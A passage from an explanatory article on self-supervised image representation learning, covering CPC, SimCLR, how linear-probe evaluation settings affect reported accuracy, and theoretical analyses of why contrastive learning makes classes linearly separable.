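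They also trained the new version on ResNet-50, the image classifier that Alain and Bengio had probed, and it scored 63.8%. ResNet-50 has 24 million parameters, slightly fewer than the original CPC encoder's 28 million. About 15 of the 23 points came from improving the method at roughly equal encoder size, and the other 8 came from moving to an encoder with 305 million parameters. Hénaff and colleagues warn that it is hard to compare their results fairly with other methods because nearly every paper used a different architecture.

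### SimCLR

SimCLR drops the grid of patches and the context network. Chen and colleagues make two altered copies, or views, of each photograph. Each view is a random crop resized to the original dimensions, with randomly distorted colours and sometimes a blur. An encoder f, by default a ResNet-50, turns each view into a representation h of 2,048 numbers, and a small projection head g turns h into a vector z of 128 numbers. They compute the loss on z. After pretraining, they discard g and fit the linear classifier to h.

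The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, sim(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|). If views i and j come from the same photograph, the loss for view i is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

where τ is the temperature. A batch of N photographs gives 2N views, and the sum runs over every view in the batch except i itself. With the default batch of 4,096 photographs, the network has to find the matching view among 8,191 candidates. The formula has the same structure as InfoNCE, with a cosine divided by τ in place of the score z · Wc.

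The value of this loss can't be compared between settings, because it can change even when the features are identical. Suppose that in a batch of two photographs, view i has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner, and of 0.1 and −0.2 with the two views of the other photograph. At τ = 1, the partner gets a probability of 0.56 and the loss is 0.58. At τ = 0.1, the probability is 0.9996 and the loss is 0.0004.

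Colour distortion makes the colour shortcut unreliable. Strengthening it from one eighth of the default to the default raised SimCLR's linear accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur raised it to 64.5%. The same changes lowered the accuracy of a supervised ResNet-50 from 77.0% to 75.7% and then to 75.4%, so augmentation settings tuned for training with labels can be wrong for training without them. Longer pretraining also raised SimCLR's linear accuracy, from 64.5% after 100 passes over ImageNet to 69.3% after 1,000.

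That 69.3% was 5.5 points above the new version of CPC on the same architecture, and higher than AMDIM scored with a network 26 times as large. A ResNet-50 with layers twice as wide scored 74.2%, and one with layers four times as wide scored 76.5%.

### What it means to match a supervised network

Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that the 76.5% matches a supervised ResNet-50. This is correct, because their supervised ResNet-50, trained for 1,000 passes with the same alterations, scored 76.3%. But the self-supervised network has 375 million parameters, about 16 times the supervised network's 24 million. The same wide architecture trained on the labels scored 78.3%.

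The table gives ImageNet top-1 accuracy for the main methods of the period, in percent. All but the last row are linear evaluations.

| Method | Year | With 24–28 million parameters | With a larger network | Parameters of the larger network (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC | 2018 | 48.7 | – | – |
| Rotation prediction | 2019 | – | 55.4 | 86 |
| AMDIM | 2019 | – | 68.1 | 626 |
| MoCo (contrastive, with stored negatives) | 2019 | 60.6 | 68.6 | 375 |
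| CPC, new version | 2020 | 63.8 | 71.5 | 305 |
| SimCLR | 2020 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 375 |
| Supervised training | | 76.3 | 78.3 | 375 |

Widening the network raised SimCLR's accuracy by 7.2 points and that of supervised training by only 2.0, which narrowed the gap between them from 7.0 points to 1.8. Chen and colleagues conclude that training without labels benefits more from bigger models. Hénaff and colleagues also found that supervised training gained little from a larger network. When they trained a network of over 500 million parameters on the labels, it scored 80.3%, about the same as the 80.2% of a supervised network with 60 million. They suggest that ImageNet labels provide too little training signal to make use of a larger network.

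Some of SimCLR's gain from width may come from the probe. A network four times as wide outputs 8,192 features instead of 2,048, so the linear classifier has four times as many weights and more dimensions in which to separate the classes. These results don't show how much of the gain comes from this and how much, if any, comes from better features. The small-network column is better for comparing methods because its encoders are nearly the same size.

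### Two lines of work

Chen and colleagues call their evaluation the "widely used linear evaluation protocol" and credit four papers: Zhang and colleagues on colouring, van den Oord and colleagues on CPC, Bachman and colleagues on AMDIM, and Kolesnikov and colleagues. They don't cite Alain and Bengio. Neither do van den Oord and colleagues, who took their ImageNet procedure from Doersch and Zisserman. For text, van den Oord and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to frozen features, a procedure they took from work on sentence vectors.

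Linear evaluation therefore didn't grow out of Alain and Bengio's paper, although the two are often mentioned together. Two groups of researchers arrived at the same classifier, one while trying to understand networks and the other while trying to compare training methods. Alain and Bengio cite a 2014 paper by Donahue and colleagues that reused the layers of a supervised image classifier for new tasks. Chen and colleagues cite it too, but only for how to split a dataset.

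The two lines of work later came together. Van den Oord and colleagues already wrote that they "probe" what their representations contain, and recent papers on image encoders routinely call the classifier a linear probe. Odonnat and colleagues draw on both lines, probing many places inside each network and using the scores to compare image encoders trained in different ways.

A researcher who uses a probe to learn what a layer contains needs the baselines and controls described earlier. Linear evaluation instead compares encoders, nearly always by how well a probe predicts the class of an image from their features. Only the order of the encoders matters, so a weakness of the probe does less harm if it affects them all equally. But the order can change if the probe favours one encoder, for example because a wider network gives the probe more features.

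### Linear evaluation in 2025 and 2026

The ImageNet scores above are now out of date, but linear evaluation has outlasted the methods it was used to compare. By 2021, newer methods such as BYOL, SwAV and SimSiam were learning without negatives. *Understand and Improve Contrastive Learning Methods for Visual Representation* (Liu, 2021), a review of the field, lists a linear classifier on frozen features first among the three usual tests, followed by fine-tuning on a few labels and transfer to other tasks.

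The procedure has changed little. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes training a single linear layer with 1,000 outputs on a frozen encoder and measuring its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same procedure ten years earlier, except that they tested every layer of the network.

The encoders are much larger and more accurate, however. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of self-supervised image encoders, the successor to DINOv2, whose largest member has 7 billion parameters. Its evaluation includes linear probes on 12 smaller datasets, such as photographs of food, cars and birds, following the procedure used for DINOv2. On the 11 datasets that also appear in SimCLR's transfer tests, the widest SimCLR network averaged 80.1% and the largest DINOv3 model averages 93.1%. This is only a rough measure of progress,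 because the evaluations differ in detail and the DINOv3 model is nearly 19 times as large.

The 7-billion-parameter model, the best of the self-supervised models, averaged 93.0% over all 12 datasets. It was slightly behind SigLIP, a smaller encoder trained on images with captions, which averaged 93.7%, and AM-RADIOv2.5, which learns from several other encoders and averaged 93.9%. Differences this small are hard to interpret, partly because scores on several of the datasets are close to 100%. All three encoders scored 99.7% on a set of flower photographs and above 99% on CIFAR-10, so those two datasets barely affect the ranking.

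ImageNet scores have also become harder to compare with older ones. According to *CanViT* (2026), DINOv3 came with a ready-made ImageNet classifier only for its largest model. For the smaller models, its developers reported accuracy on ImageNet-ReaL, which uses corrected labels for the same validation images, instead of standard top-1 accuracy. An ImageNet-ReaL score can't be compared directly with SimCLR's 76.5%, because the same predictions can score differently under the two sets of labels. The CanViT researchers trained linear probes for five smaller DINOv3 models and matched or beat the best published ImageNet-ReaL score for each. They used images of 512 × 512 pixels, while SimCLR's were 224 × 224, and larger images give the encoder more detail.

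Odonnat and colleagues avoid the problem of size by using the 307-million-parameter versions of ViT, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2. But even at a fixed size, the score depends on where the probe reads the features. For ViT, moving the probe from the residual stream after the last block to the output of the non-linear function inside that block raised the average score over 18 datasets from 66.0% to 68.2%, and the score on photographs of food from 73.2% to 80.5%. A two-point gap between encoders could therefore be due entirely to probing them in different places.

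## Running a linear evaluation, and the settings that move the score

Where the probe reads the features is only one of the settings that each research group chooses for itself. A linear evaluation on ImageNet usually follows these steps:

1. Freeze the encoder. No gradient may reach its weights, and batch normalisation should use the averages it stored during pretraining, so that an image's features don't depend on the other images in the batch.
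2. Discard the projection head, if pretraining used one.
3. Choose the features, meaning which layer to read and how to turn its output into one vector per image.
4. Choose how to alter the labelled training images. Random crops and horizontal flips are common. Test images get a fixed central crop.
5. Train a linear layer with 1,000 outputs on the features, using the cross-entropy loss.
6. Choose the learning rate and any other settings by their accuracy on labelled training images held back from step 5.
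7. Run the chosen probe once on the test images and report top-1 accuracy.

### Three published recipes

Van den Oord and colleagues give their settings for CPC, and Chen and colleagues give theirs for SimCLR. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (De Plaen, Jha and colleagues, 2026) evaluates MULAN, which trains an encoder to match several kinds of altered view of an image. All three recipes train the linear layer by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of images.

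| | CPC (2018) | SimCLR (2020) | MULAN (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |
| Features per image | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Batch size | 2,048 | 4,096 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001 | 1.6 | 0.005, falling gradually |
| Passes over the training images | about 136 | 90 | 100 |
| Updates | 85,000 | about 28,000 | about 250,000 |

The learning rates differ by a factor of 320, partly because larger batches usually go with larger rates. SimCLR sets the rate at 0.1 for every 256 images in the batch. By that rule, MULAN's batch of 512 would get a rate of 0.2, 40 times the rate MULAN uses.

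SimCLR and MULAN prepare images in almost the same way. Both train the linear layer on random crops resized to 224 × 224 pixels, half of them flipped, without the colour distortion and blur used in pretraining. For testing, both shrink the image to 256 pixels and keep the central 224 × 224. Neither penalises large weights.

Random crops take a lot of computation because the encoder has to process a new crop of every image in every pass. SimCLR's 90 passes over 1.28 million images take about 115 million runs of the encoder. Chen and colleagues got about the same score with less computation by attaching the linear layer to the encoder during pretraining, behind a stop-gradient, and training both at once.

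On the 12 smaller datasets in their transfer tests, they used no alterations, so the classifier could train on stored features. They fitted it with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and added a penalty on the squared weights.

### Learning rates and the scale of the features

De Plaen and colleagues standardise each feature using its mean and variance on ImageNet, so that they don't need to tune the learning rate for each encoder. The usual reason for standardising is a penalty on large weights, which MULAN's probe doesn't have, but the scale of the features also affects gradient descent.

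If one encoder's features are c times as large as another's but otherwise identical, its probe needs a learning rate 1/c² as large to train in the same way. The gradient for each weight is the error in the class's probability multiplied by the feature, so it is c times as large. The score multiplies the weight by the feature again, so one update changes the scores c² times as much. With features 10 times as large, the probe needs one-hundredth of the learning rate.

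Standardising the features changes only how quickly an unpenalised linear probe trains. It doesn't change what the probe can express, because the weights and biases can compensate for the shift and rescaling.

The learning rate affects the score because 90 or 100 passes over the training data usually don't reach the optimum. If they did, the learning rate wouldn't matter, since the loss is convex. The best learning rate also depends on how the features correlate with one another, which standardising each feature separately doesn't change. Standardising therefore makes a single learning rate more reasonable for many encoders, but not equally good for all of them.

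### Why the probe goes before the projection head

SimCLR computes its loss on z = g(h), the output of a small projection head, but linear evaluation uses h, the encoder's output. Chen and colleagues compared the default head, which has one hidden layer and a ReLU, with a linear head and with no head. Linear-evaluation accuracy with the default head was about 3 points higher than with the linear head and more than 10 points higher than with no head. The size of the head's output made little difference.

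Even with SimCLR's default projection head, the representation before the head (h) scored more than 10 points higher than the one after it (z). That is almost twice the 5.5-point gap between SimCLR and CPC v2 on the same architecture, so probing z instead of h could easily reverse the order of two methods.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that the contrastive loss makes the head discard information that may be useful for later tasks, such as colour and orientation. The loss rewards z for staying the same when the image is cropped or recoloured. For example, suppose h contains one number for the kind of object and another for its orientation, and pretraining rotates the images at random. The head g can ignore the second number while h keeps it. Without a head, the loss acts on h directly, so the encoder has to drop the orientation.

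To test this, they trained networks to predict, using either h or g(h), which alteration an image had undergone. Both h and g(h) had 2,048 numbers, so that size wouldn't affect the comparison. For the last three rows of the table, they added the alteration being tested to pretraining. These probes had hidden layers, so the accuracies, given as percentages, are not linear-probe accuracies.

| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Before the head | After the head |
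|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
| Rotation by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Original or with added noise | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Original or filtered to show edges | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

Even a non-linear probe predicts rotation from the head's output barely better than guessing. This is good evidence that the head discards information about some alterations, but weaker evidence that discarding it causes the 10-point gap, because the probes predicted alterations and the gap is in recognising objects. The greyscale row also fits this explanation poorly. Pretraining turns a fifth of the views grey, so the training loss favours a z that is unaffected by the change, yet a probe can still detect it 97.4% of the time.

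Another of their measurements suggests that the head also discards other information. They found that the weight matrix of a linear head with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs had only a few large eigenvalues. Such a matrix shrinks most directions of h almost to zero, whether or not they have anything to do with the alterations. A direct test of the conjecture would compare a task that needs orientation or colour with one that doesn't, and check whether the gap between h and z is larger for the first.

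Some newer methods train without a head, so there is no choice to make between two sets of features. *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) presents a method for medical images that applies its loss directly to the encoder's output and keeps the features of different images apart by using a stored vector for each training image. On collections of 2D and 3D medical images, it beat the other self-supervised methods tested at batch sizes from 1 to 64. Not every method needs a head, then, but this doesn't test Chen and colleagues' explanation, because the loss is different too. De Plaen and colleagues still use a head and read the features before it.

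### How the shape of the features changes the probe

For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, common choices of features give linear layers of very different sizes:

| Features | Numbers per image | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| CPC, averaged over the grid | 1,024 | 1.0 |
| A 3 × 3 grid of 1,024 channels, not averaged | 9,216 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-50, averaged | 2,048 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50 with layers four times as wide, averaged | 8,192 | 8.2 |
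| ViT-S, class token of the last layer | 384 | 0.4 |
| ViT-S, class tokens of the last four layers | 1,536 | 1.5 |
| ViT-B, class token and averaged patches | 1,536 | 1.5 |

Van den Oord and colleagues used the settings in the first row, while the earlier study they compared against used those in the second. Averaging over the same 3 × 3 grid forces the probe to give each feature the same weight at all nine positions. A probe on the full grid can copy any probe on the averages by giving each position one ninth of the weight, so its best training loss can't be worse. It can also learn that a feature matters more at the top of the picture than at the bottom, which a probe on the averages can't.

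More features can also cause overfitting when there are few labels. One of the transfer datasets, Caltech-101, has 30 training images for each of about 100 classes, or about 3,000 in total. The widest SimCLR network has 8,192 features, enough by Cover's count to separate any two-class labelling of so few images, so the choice of penalty matters a lot. For each dataset, Chen and colleagues tried 45 logarithmically spaced penalties from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁵.

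Vision transformers offer more choices of input for the probe. Many have a class token, which summarises the image, and a probe can read that token, the average of the patch tokens, or both, from one layer or several. De Plaen and colleagues follow the choices made for DINO, the 2021 method that DINOv2 and DINOv3 build on. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, they concatenate the class tokens of the last four layers. For ViT-B, which is twice as wide, they concatenate the last layer's class token with the average of its patch tokens.

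Both recipes give the probe 1,536 features, so the two probes are the same size. But the ViT-S score reflects four layers together, and the last layer alone would supply only a quarter of those features. The change of recipe also complicates comparisons between the two encoder sizes. MULAN's accuracy rises from 74.5% with ViT-S to 78.3% with ViT-B, and DINO's from 77.0% to 78.2%. De Plaen and colleagues take MULAN's larger gain as a sign that it benefits more from a bigger encoder. Comparing the two gains is reasonable because both methods switch recipes in the same way, but neither gain comes from size alone.

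### When a "linear" head has a hidden layer

All the choices above keep the probe linear in the features, as do joining features from several layers, averaging over positions, and standardising with a fixed mean and variance. Adding a hidden layer with a non-linear function such as a ReLU makes the probe non-linear, even if a paper calls it a linear head or linear evaluation.

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised CPC's accuracy on speech sounds by 7.9 points, which is more than most new methods gain over the one before. It also makes the probe bigger, and with 2,048 features, a hidden layer of the same width raises the number of weights for ImageNet from 2.0 million to 6.2 million. Scores from such a probe can still be informative, but only when compared with scores from the same kind of probe.

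### How much tuning an encoder gets

Settings that work for one encoder can make another look worse than it is. Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prototypes Collapse*, encountered this with a family of methods that includes DINO. These methods train the encoder to assign altered copies of an image to the same prototypes, learned vectors that act as cluster centres. In many of them, most prototypes end up nearly identical. DINO started with 60,000 prototypes and finished with 908 distinct ones. Arteaga and colleagues kept all the prototypes distinct by training them separately from the encoder, and added this change to an existing method called CARP.

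When they first evaluated their models with DINO's published settings, the linear scores were much lower than they expected from a nearest-neighbour test, which classifies an image by the labels of the training images with the most similar features. They don't report how much lower. They then searched over a grid of settings, as the developers of CAPI, a related method, had done. By their count, CAPI's developers tried 30 configurations for each linear evaluation, and DINOv2's tried over 100.

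Here are their results for ViT-S after the search, next to DINO's published scores, in percent:

| Method | Passes over ImageNet in pretraining | Nearest neighbours | Linear evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 300 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| CARP with separate prototypes | 300 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| DINO | 800 | 74.5 | 77.0 |
| CARP with separate prototypes | 800 | 75.3 | 76.4 |

Their method leads on nearest neighbours in both comparisons, but on linear evaluation it ties with DINO after 300 passes and trails it after 800. They think further tuning could improve the linear scores, and recommend judging their models by nearest neighbours instead, since that test needs no fitting. They may be right, but their method also does best on that test. The two tests measure different things, so an encoder can do better on one even when the other is well tuned.

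They attribute the low scores to DINO's settings, which they say suit encoders whose prototypes have collapsed. They point out that DINO and a related method, iBOT, do well with those settings, while evaluations of methods with more varied prototypes search a wider range. The pattern isn't clear-cut, because they put iBOT and DINOv2 in opposite groups even though, by their own count, iBOT kept 37% of its prototypes distinct and DINOv2 only slightly more, at 43%. Their finding that one fixed recipe worked badly for their models doesn't depend on this explanation.

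A fair comparison runs the same hyperparameter search for every encoder. If a group tries 100 settings for its own method and copies its rivals' scores from older papers, some of its lead may come from the search. A single fixed recipe can also be unfair, because it favours the encoder it was designed for. Standardising the features makes a fixed recipe fairer, but researchers still have to choose which layers to read and how long to train.

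### Choosing settings without the test images

A wide search over settings is safe only if the settings are compared on held-out training images. Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, set aside 20% of the labelled training images, with each class in its usual proportion, and trained their probes on the other 80%. They chose the setting with the highest accuracy on the 20% and reported its test score. In their transfer tests, Chen and colleagues chose the penalty and then retrained the classifier on the training and validation images together, so the final probe could learn from the held-out images too.

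Researchers nearly always report ImageNet accuracy on the 50,000 official validation images, so these serve as the test set. If a paper describes tuning on "the validation set", the researchers may have tuned on the same images they used to report accuracy. To avoid this, they have to hold out some training images for tuning, as Hénaff and colleagues did for CPC.

Suppose 100 settings all have a true accuracy of 75%. On 50,000 images, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.19 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 100 scores would be about 0.5 points above the true accuracy, or about 1.1 points above it on a test set of 10,000 images. The actual bias is smaller because the probes are tested on the same images and use similar features, so their errors are strongly correlated. But half a point is more than the difference between some published methods.

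De Plaen and colleagues used one fixed recipe for their linear evaluations. They also fine-tuned the encoder on 1% or 10% of the labels, trying five learning rates and two training lengths, and reported the test accuracy of the best combination. They don't mention using held-out images to choose that combination.

### Seeds and the noise between runs

Training an encoder twice with different random seeds gives two different linear scores. Erol and colleagues changed how SimCLR's loss treats the most similar negatives, and reported most of their linear scores with 95% confidence intervals. The table shows four of their comparisons, in percent.

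| Dataset and encoder | Original loss | Changed loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.55 ± 0.40 | 81.89 ± 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 51.15 ± 0.43 | 55.97 ± 1.21 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 30.76 | 30.66 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-S | 33.12 | 36.53 |

The CIFAR-100 gain is much larger than the uncertainty. On CIFAR-10 the intervals overlap, and the gain of 0.34 points is smaller than the uncertainty in the difference, which is about ± 0.5 points if the two sets of runs are independent. The Tiny-ImageNet scores have no intervals, so it's hard to tell how much of the 3.4-point gain with ViT-S would remain in another run. Erol and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across datasets and encoders, but the linear score fell slightly with ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet.

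Refitting only the linear layer with a different seed should give nearly the same score, because the loss is convex and the features are fixed. Repeating the pretraining with different seeds shows how much the method itself varies, which matters when comparing methods. Statistical tests can miss this variation. To compare two models, Chen and colleagues randomly swapped the models' predictions on each test image, computed the difference in accuracy, and repeated this 100,000 times to see how often chance alone gave a gap as large as the real one. They point out that this covers only the noise from having a limited number of test images, not variation between training runs.

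Papers that report single runs usually do so because pretraining takes a lot of compute. De Plaen and colleagues needed 72 hours on four GPUs to pretrain one ResNet-50 for 200 passes, so five seeds would take 15 days. Repetition is easier with small datasets. Almpanakis and Kreshuk averaged all their results over five seeds and gave every method the same training and test images.

### A checklist for reading a linear accuracy

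- Note the encoder's size, its pretraining data, the length of pretraining and the image resolution. BYOL, a method without negatives, scored 70.7% after 200 passes over ImageNet and 74.3% after 1,000, with the same ResNet-50.
- Check that the features come from before the projection head.
- Count the numbers per image that reach the linear layer. If one method's probe gets several times as many as another's, part of the gap may come from the probe.
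- Look for a hidden layer or a non-linear function between the frozen features and the class scores.
- Find out how many settings the researchers tried for their own method and how many for each rival. Scores copied from other papers come with other searches.
- Find out which images they used to choose the settings. On ImageNet, "validation" may mean the test images.
- Compare the gap between methods with the spread between pretraining runs. If there was only one run of each, treat a gap of less than a point as undecided.
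- Check the metric. Almpanakis and Kreshuk report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of each class. If 90% of images belong to one of two classes, always guessing that class scores 90% on top-1 accuracy and 50% on balanced accuracy.
- Check the supervised baseline too. MULAN's 76.7% with a ResNet-50 is higher than the 76.3% that Chen and colleagues got by training the same architecture on the labels, but lower than the 80.5% that De Plaen and colleagues list for a supervised ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe.

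## Why training without labels can make classes linearly separable

An encoder does well on linear evaluation when flat boundaries can separate the classes in its representations. A contrastive loss only trains the encoder to match two altered copies of the same photograph, without labels such as "cat" or "dog". Theorists have proved that this training can still make the classes linearly separable if the alterations, called augmentations, relate to the classes in the right way. They disagree about whether real augmentations meet this condition and how much the network's architecture contributes.

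### Pairs drawn from the same class

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assume that the data comes from latent classes, which exist although nobody reveals them to the encoder f. In each training example, x and x⁺ are two independent draws from one class, and x⁻ comes from a class picked afresh. With ℓ(v) = log2(1 + e^(−v)), the loss is the average of

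ℓ( f(x)·f(x⁺) − f(x)·f(x⁻) )

which is InfoNCE with two candidates, in bits. They compare it with the loss of a simple linear rule that assigns x to the class whose mean activation has the larger dot product with f(x). The argument has three steps:

1. Because ℓ is convex, replacing f(x⁺) and f(x⁻) with the means of their classes can't raise the average loss.
2. If the two classes differ, the loss after this replacement is the loss of the mean rule at telling them apart.
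3. If the two classes are the same, the means cancel and the loss is ℓ(0) = 1.

Let τ be the probability that the two classes are the same. The contrastive loss is then at least (1 − τ) times the mean rule's loss, plus τ, which rearranges to

loss of the mean rule ≤ (contrastive loss − τ) / (1 − τ).

The best linear probe does at least as well as the mean rule. With ten equally common classes, τ is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.4 guarantees that the mean rule's loss, averaged over pairs of classes, is at most 1/3. Since ℓ is at least 1 whenever the rule is wrong, its average error rate is also at most 1/3. An encoder that outputs only zeros has a contrastive loss of 1, for which the bound guarantees nothing.

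The bound is useful only if the contrastive loss can get low, and negatives from the same class as x make that harder. The average loss on these "class collisions" is at least 1, and it is higher if the class's activations are widely spread. Adding negatives makes collisions more likely, and Arora and colleagues note that too many can hurt performance.

The bigger problem is the assumption that x and x⁺ are independent draws from a class. Two random cat photographs have little in common except the cat, so an encoder that matches them has to represent cats. Two crops of one photograph also share the background and the lighting, so an encoder could match them without representing the cat. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends the assumption by treating the latent classes as narrow, such as one type of car. That helps, but two crops of one photograph still have much more in common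 than two photographs of the same type of car.

### A graph that links augmented images

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) drops the independence assumption. It describes the data as an augmentation graph, whose vertices are all the views that augmentation could produce from any image in the population. The weight w(x, x′) of the link between two views is the probability of getting that pair by picking a random image and augmenting it twice. Two views of different bulldogs may have no direct link, but a chain of similar bulldogs can connect them. Links between views of a dog and views of a cat should be very rare.

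Let w(x) be the total weight of the links at x. Dividing each w(x, x′) by √(w(x)·w(x′)) gives the normalised adjacency matrix. If all views are equally common, each entry is the probability that x has x′ as its partner. An eigenvector of this matrix gives one number to every view, and if its eigenvalue is close to 1, linked views get nearly equal numbers. Spectral clustering, an older method for dividing a graph into groups, uses the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as k features for each vertex.

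Nobody could store such a matrix for all possible images, so HaoChen and colleagues train a network to produce the features instead. They look for features whose dot products reproduce the matrix with the least squared error. With √w(x)·f(x) as the features of x, each entry contributes

( w(x, x′) / √(w(x)·w(x′)) − √(w(x)·w(x′)) · f(x)·f(x′) )²

The square expands into a constant, the term −2·w(x, x′)·f(x)·f(x′), and the term w(x)·w(x′)·(f(x)·f(x′))². Since w(x, x′) is the probability of a matching pair and w(x)·w(x′) that of an independent pair, the sum over all pairs is, apart from the constant,

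L(f) = −2·E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²].

The spectral contrastive loss, like the SimCLR loss, pulls the two views of an image together and pushes independent views apart. A network that minimises it recovers the top k eigenvectors, except for an invertible linear transformation and a positive rescaling of each view's features. Neither changes the predictions a linear probe can make.

### Two cats and two dogs

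Suppose there are two cats, A and B, and two dogs, C and D, and each vertex stands for all the views that look most like one of these images. A view's partner belongs to the same vertex with probability 0.5, to the other animal of its class with probability 0.4, and to each animal of the other class with probability 0.05. In the matrix of these probabilities, the row for A is (0.5, 0.4, 0.05, 0.05). Multiplying this row by the vector (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.8. The other rows give 0.8, −0.8 and −0.8, so the vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8.

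Now suppose A and C were photographed on grass and B and D on a carpet, and the augmentations leave the background as the most visible feature. Then the A–C and B–D links are 0.4, and all the others are 0.05.

| Eigenvector (A, B, C, D) | What it separates | Eigenvalue, links by animal | Eigenvalue, links by background |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Cats from dogs | 0.8 | 0.1 |
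| (1, −1, 1, −1) | Grass from carpet | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | A and D from B and C | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An encoder with two features keeps the top two eigenvectors. With links by animal, both cats get the features (1, 0.89) and both dogs get (1, −0.89), so a probe that checks the sign of the second number classifies all four images correctly. With links by background, A and C get identical features, and so do B and D. Any probe then gives the cat and the dog in each pair the same answer, so it gets two of the four images right, which is chance. A probe for grass versus carpet would get all four right.

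The spectral contrastive loss is −1.64 for both encoders, because its minimum is minus the sum of the squared eigenvalues kept, −(1 + 0.64). So you can't tell from the pretraining loss which encoder is good for distinguishing cats from dogs.

### The guarantee for a linear probe

HaoChen and colleagues use this to prove a bound. Suppose there are two classes, all views are equally common, and each view is labeled 1 or 0. Let δ be the probability that two views of one image have different labels, and let λ be 1 minus the largest eigenvalue that the encoder leaves out. If δ is small, linked views mostly have equal labels, so the list of labels is close to a linear combination of the top eigenvectors. The best linear function of the features predicts the labels with a mean squared error of at most δ / (2λ).

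In the example, λ is 0.9. With links by animal, δ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.056, while the actual error is 0. With links by background, δ is 0.45 and the bound is 0.25, which is the error of always answering 0.5.

Their main theorem replaces these quantities with ones that are easier to interpret. For a task with r classes and at least 2r features, the probe's error rate is at most about

α / ρ²

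leaving out constants and logarithms. Here α is the error rate of the best possible classifier that has to name an image's class from a single augmented view. To define ρ, divide the graph into half as many parts as there are features, and for each part find the share of its link weight that leads outside. Among all such divisions, ρ is the smallest possible value of the largest share. A large ρ means that the graph has no natural division into that many parts. The features must therefore outnumber the natural clusters by at least two to one. A class may contain several clusters, such as breeds of dog, because the probe can merge them.

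HaoChen and colleagues also trained encoders with their loss and scored them by linear evaluation. After 800 passes over CIFAR-10, their method reached 92.1%, compared with 90.6% for SimCLR and 91.4% for SimSiam. After 100 passes over ImageNet, it reached 67.0%, between SimCLR's 66.5% and SimSiam's 68.1%. On the smaller datasets, each score is the best of three settings of the feature length, and on Tiny-ImageNet the worst setting scored 9 points lower than the best. These results show that the loss is practical, but they don't test the theorem's assumptions about the graph. The theorem also applies to the output that the loss acts on, whereas the experiments probed the layer before a projection head.

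### Good loss, useless features

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) argues that such bounds can be too loose to guarantee anything. In its main example, an input is a list of numbers that are each 1 or −1, and the label depends only on the first few. An augmentation multiplies all the others by one random number between 0 and 1. Although this changes only numbers irrelevant to the label, it preserves their signs, so every view reveals its original input. Views of different inputs therefore never coincide, and the graph splits into a separate piece for each input.

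| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible loss, good features | 4.939 | 100 |
| Best possible loss, bad features | 4.939 | 50 |
| Multilayer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Multilayer network, penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5 |

Of the three trained encoders, the linear one had the worst loss but the best features. A linear function of a shrinking number shrinks with it, so a linear encoder can make two views agree only by relying on the numbers that stay fixed. A multilayer network can also match views using irrelevant numbers, because it can output the sign of a shrinking number, which is the same in every view.

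Saunshi and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever views of different images never overlap. Shuffling which image gets which features doesn't raise any encoder's loss, because the views of an image still match one another and still differ from those of other images. But the shuffle mixes the classes at random, so if there are far more images than features, no linear probe does much better than chance. A bound that depends only on the augmentations, the loss and the number of features must also hold for the shuffled encoder, so it can't guarantee much better than chance either. In the four-image example, removing all links between different images would raise every eigenvalue to 1, so the cat-or-dog feature and the background feature would tie.

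To test whether real augmentations overlap, they trained a network on the 5,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class to identify which image a view came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on new views, and results for the other classes were similar. This is weaker evidence against HaoChen and colleagues than it looks, because their graph covers every image in the population. They expect a graph of the training images alone to have almost no edges, since two training images almost never share a view.

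The experiments with different architectures are stronger evidence. With SimCLR's full set of augmentations, a ResNet, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (which uses neither convolution nor attention) had similar losses and accuracies on CIFAR-10. Without random cropping, their accuracies differed more. Saunshi and colleagues then added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image, which identified it without visibly changing it. The vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their probes did little better than chance. The ResNet ignored the pixels, and its probe still did well.

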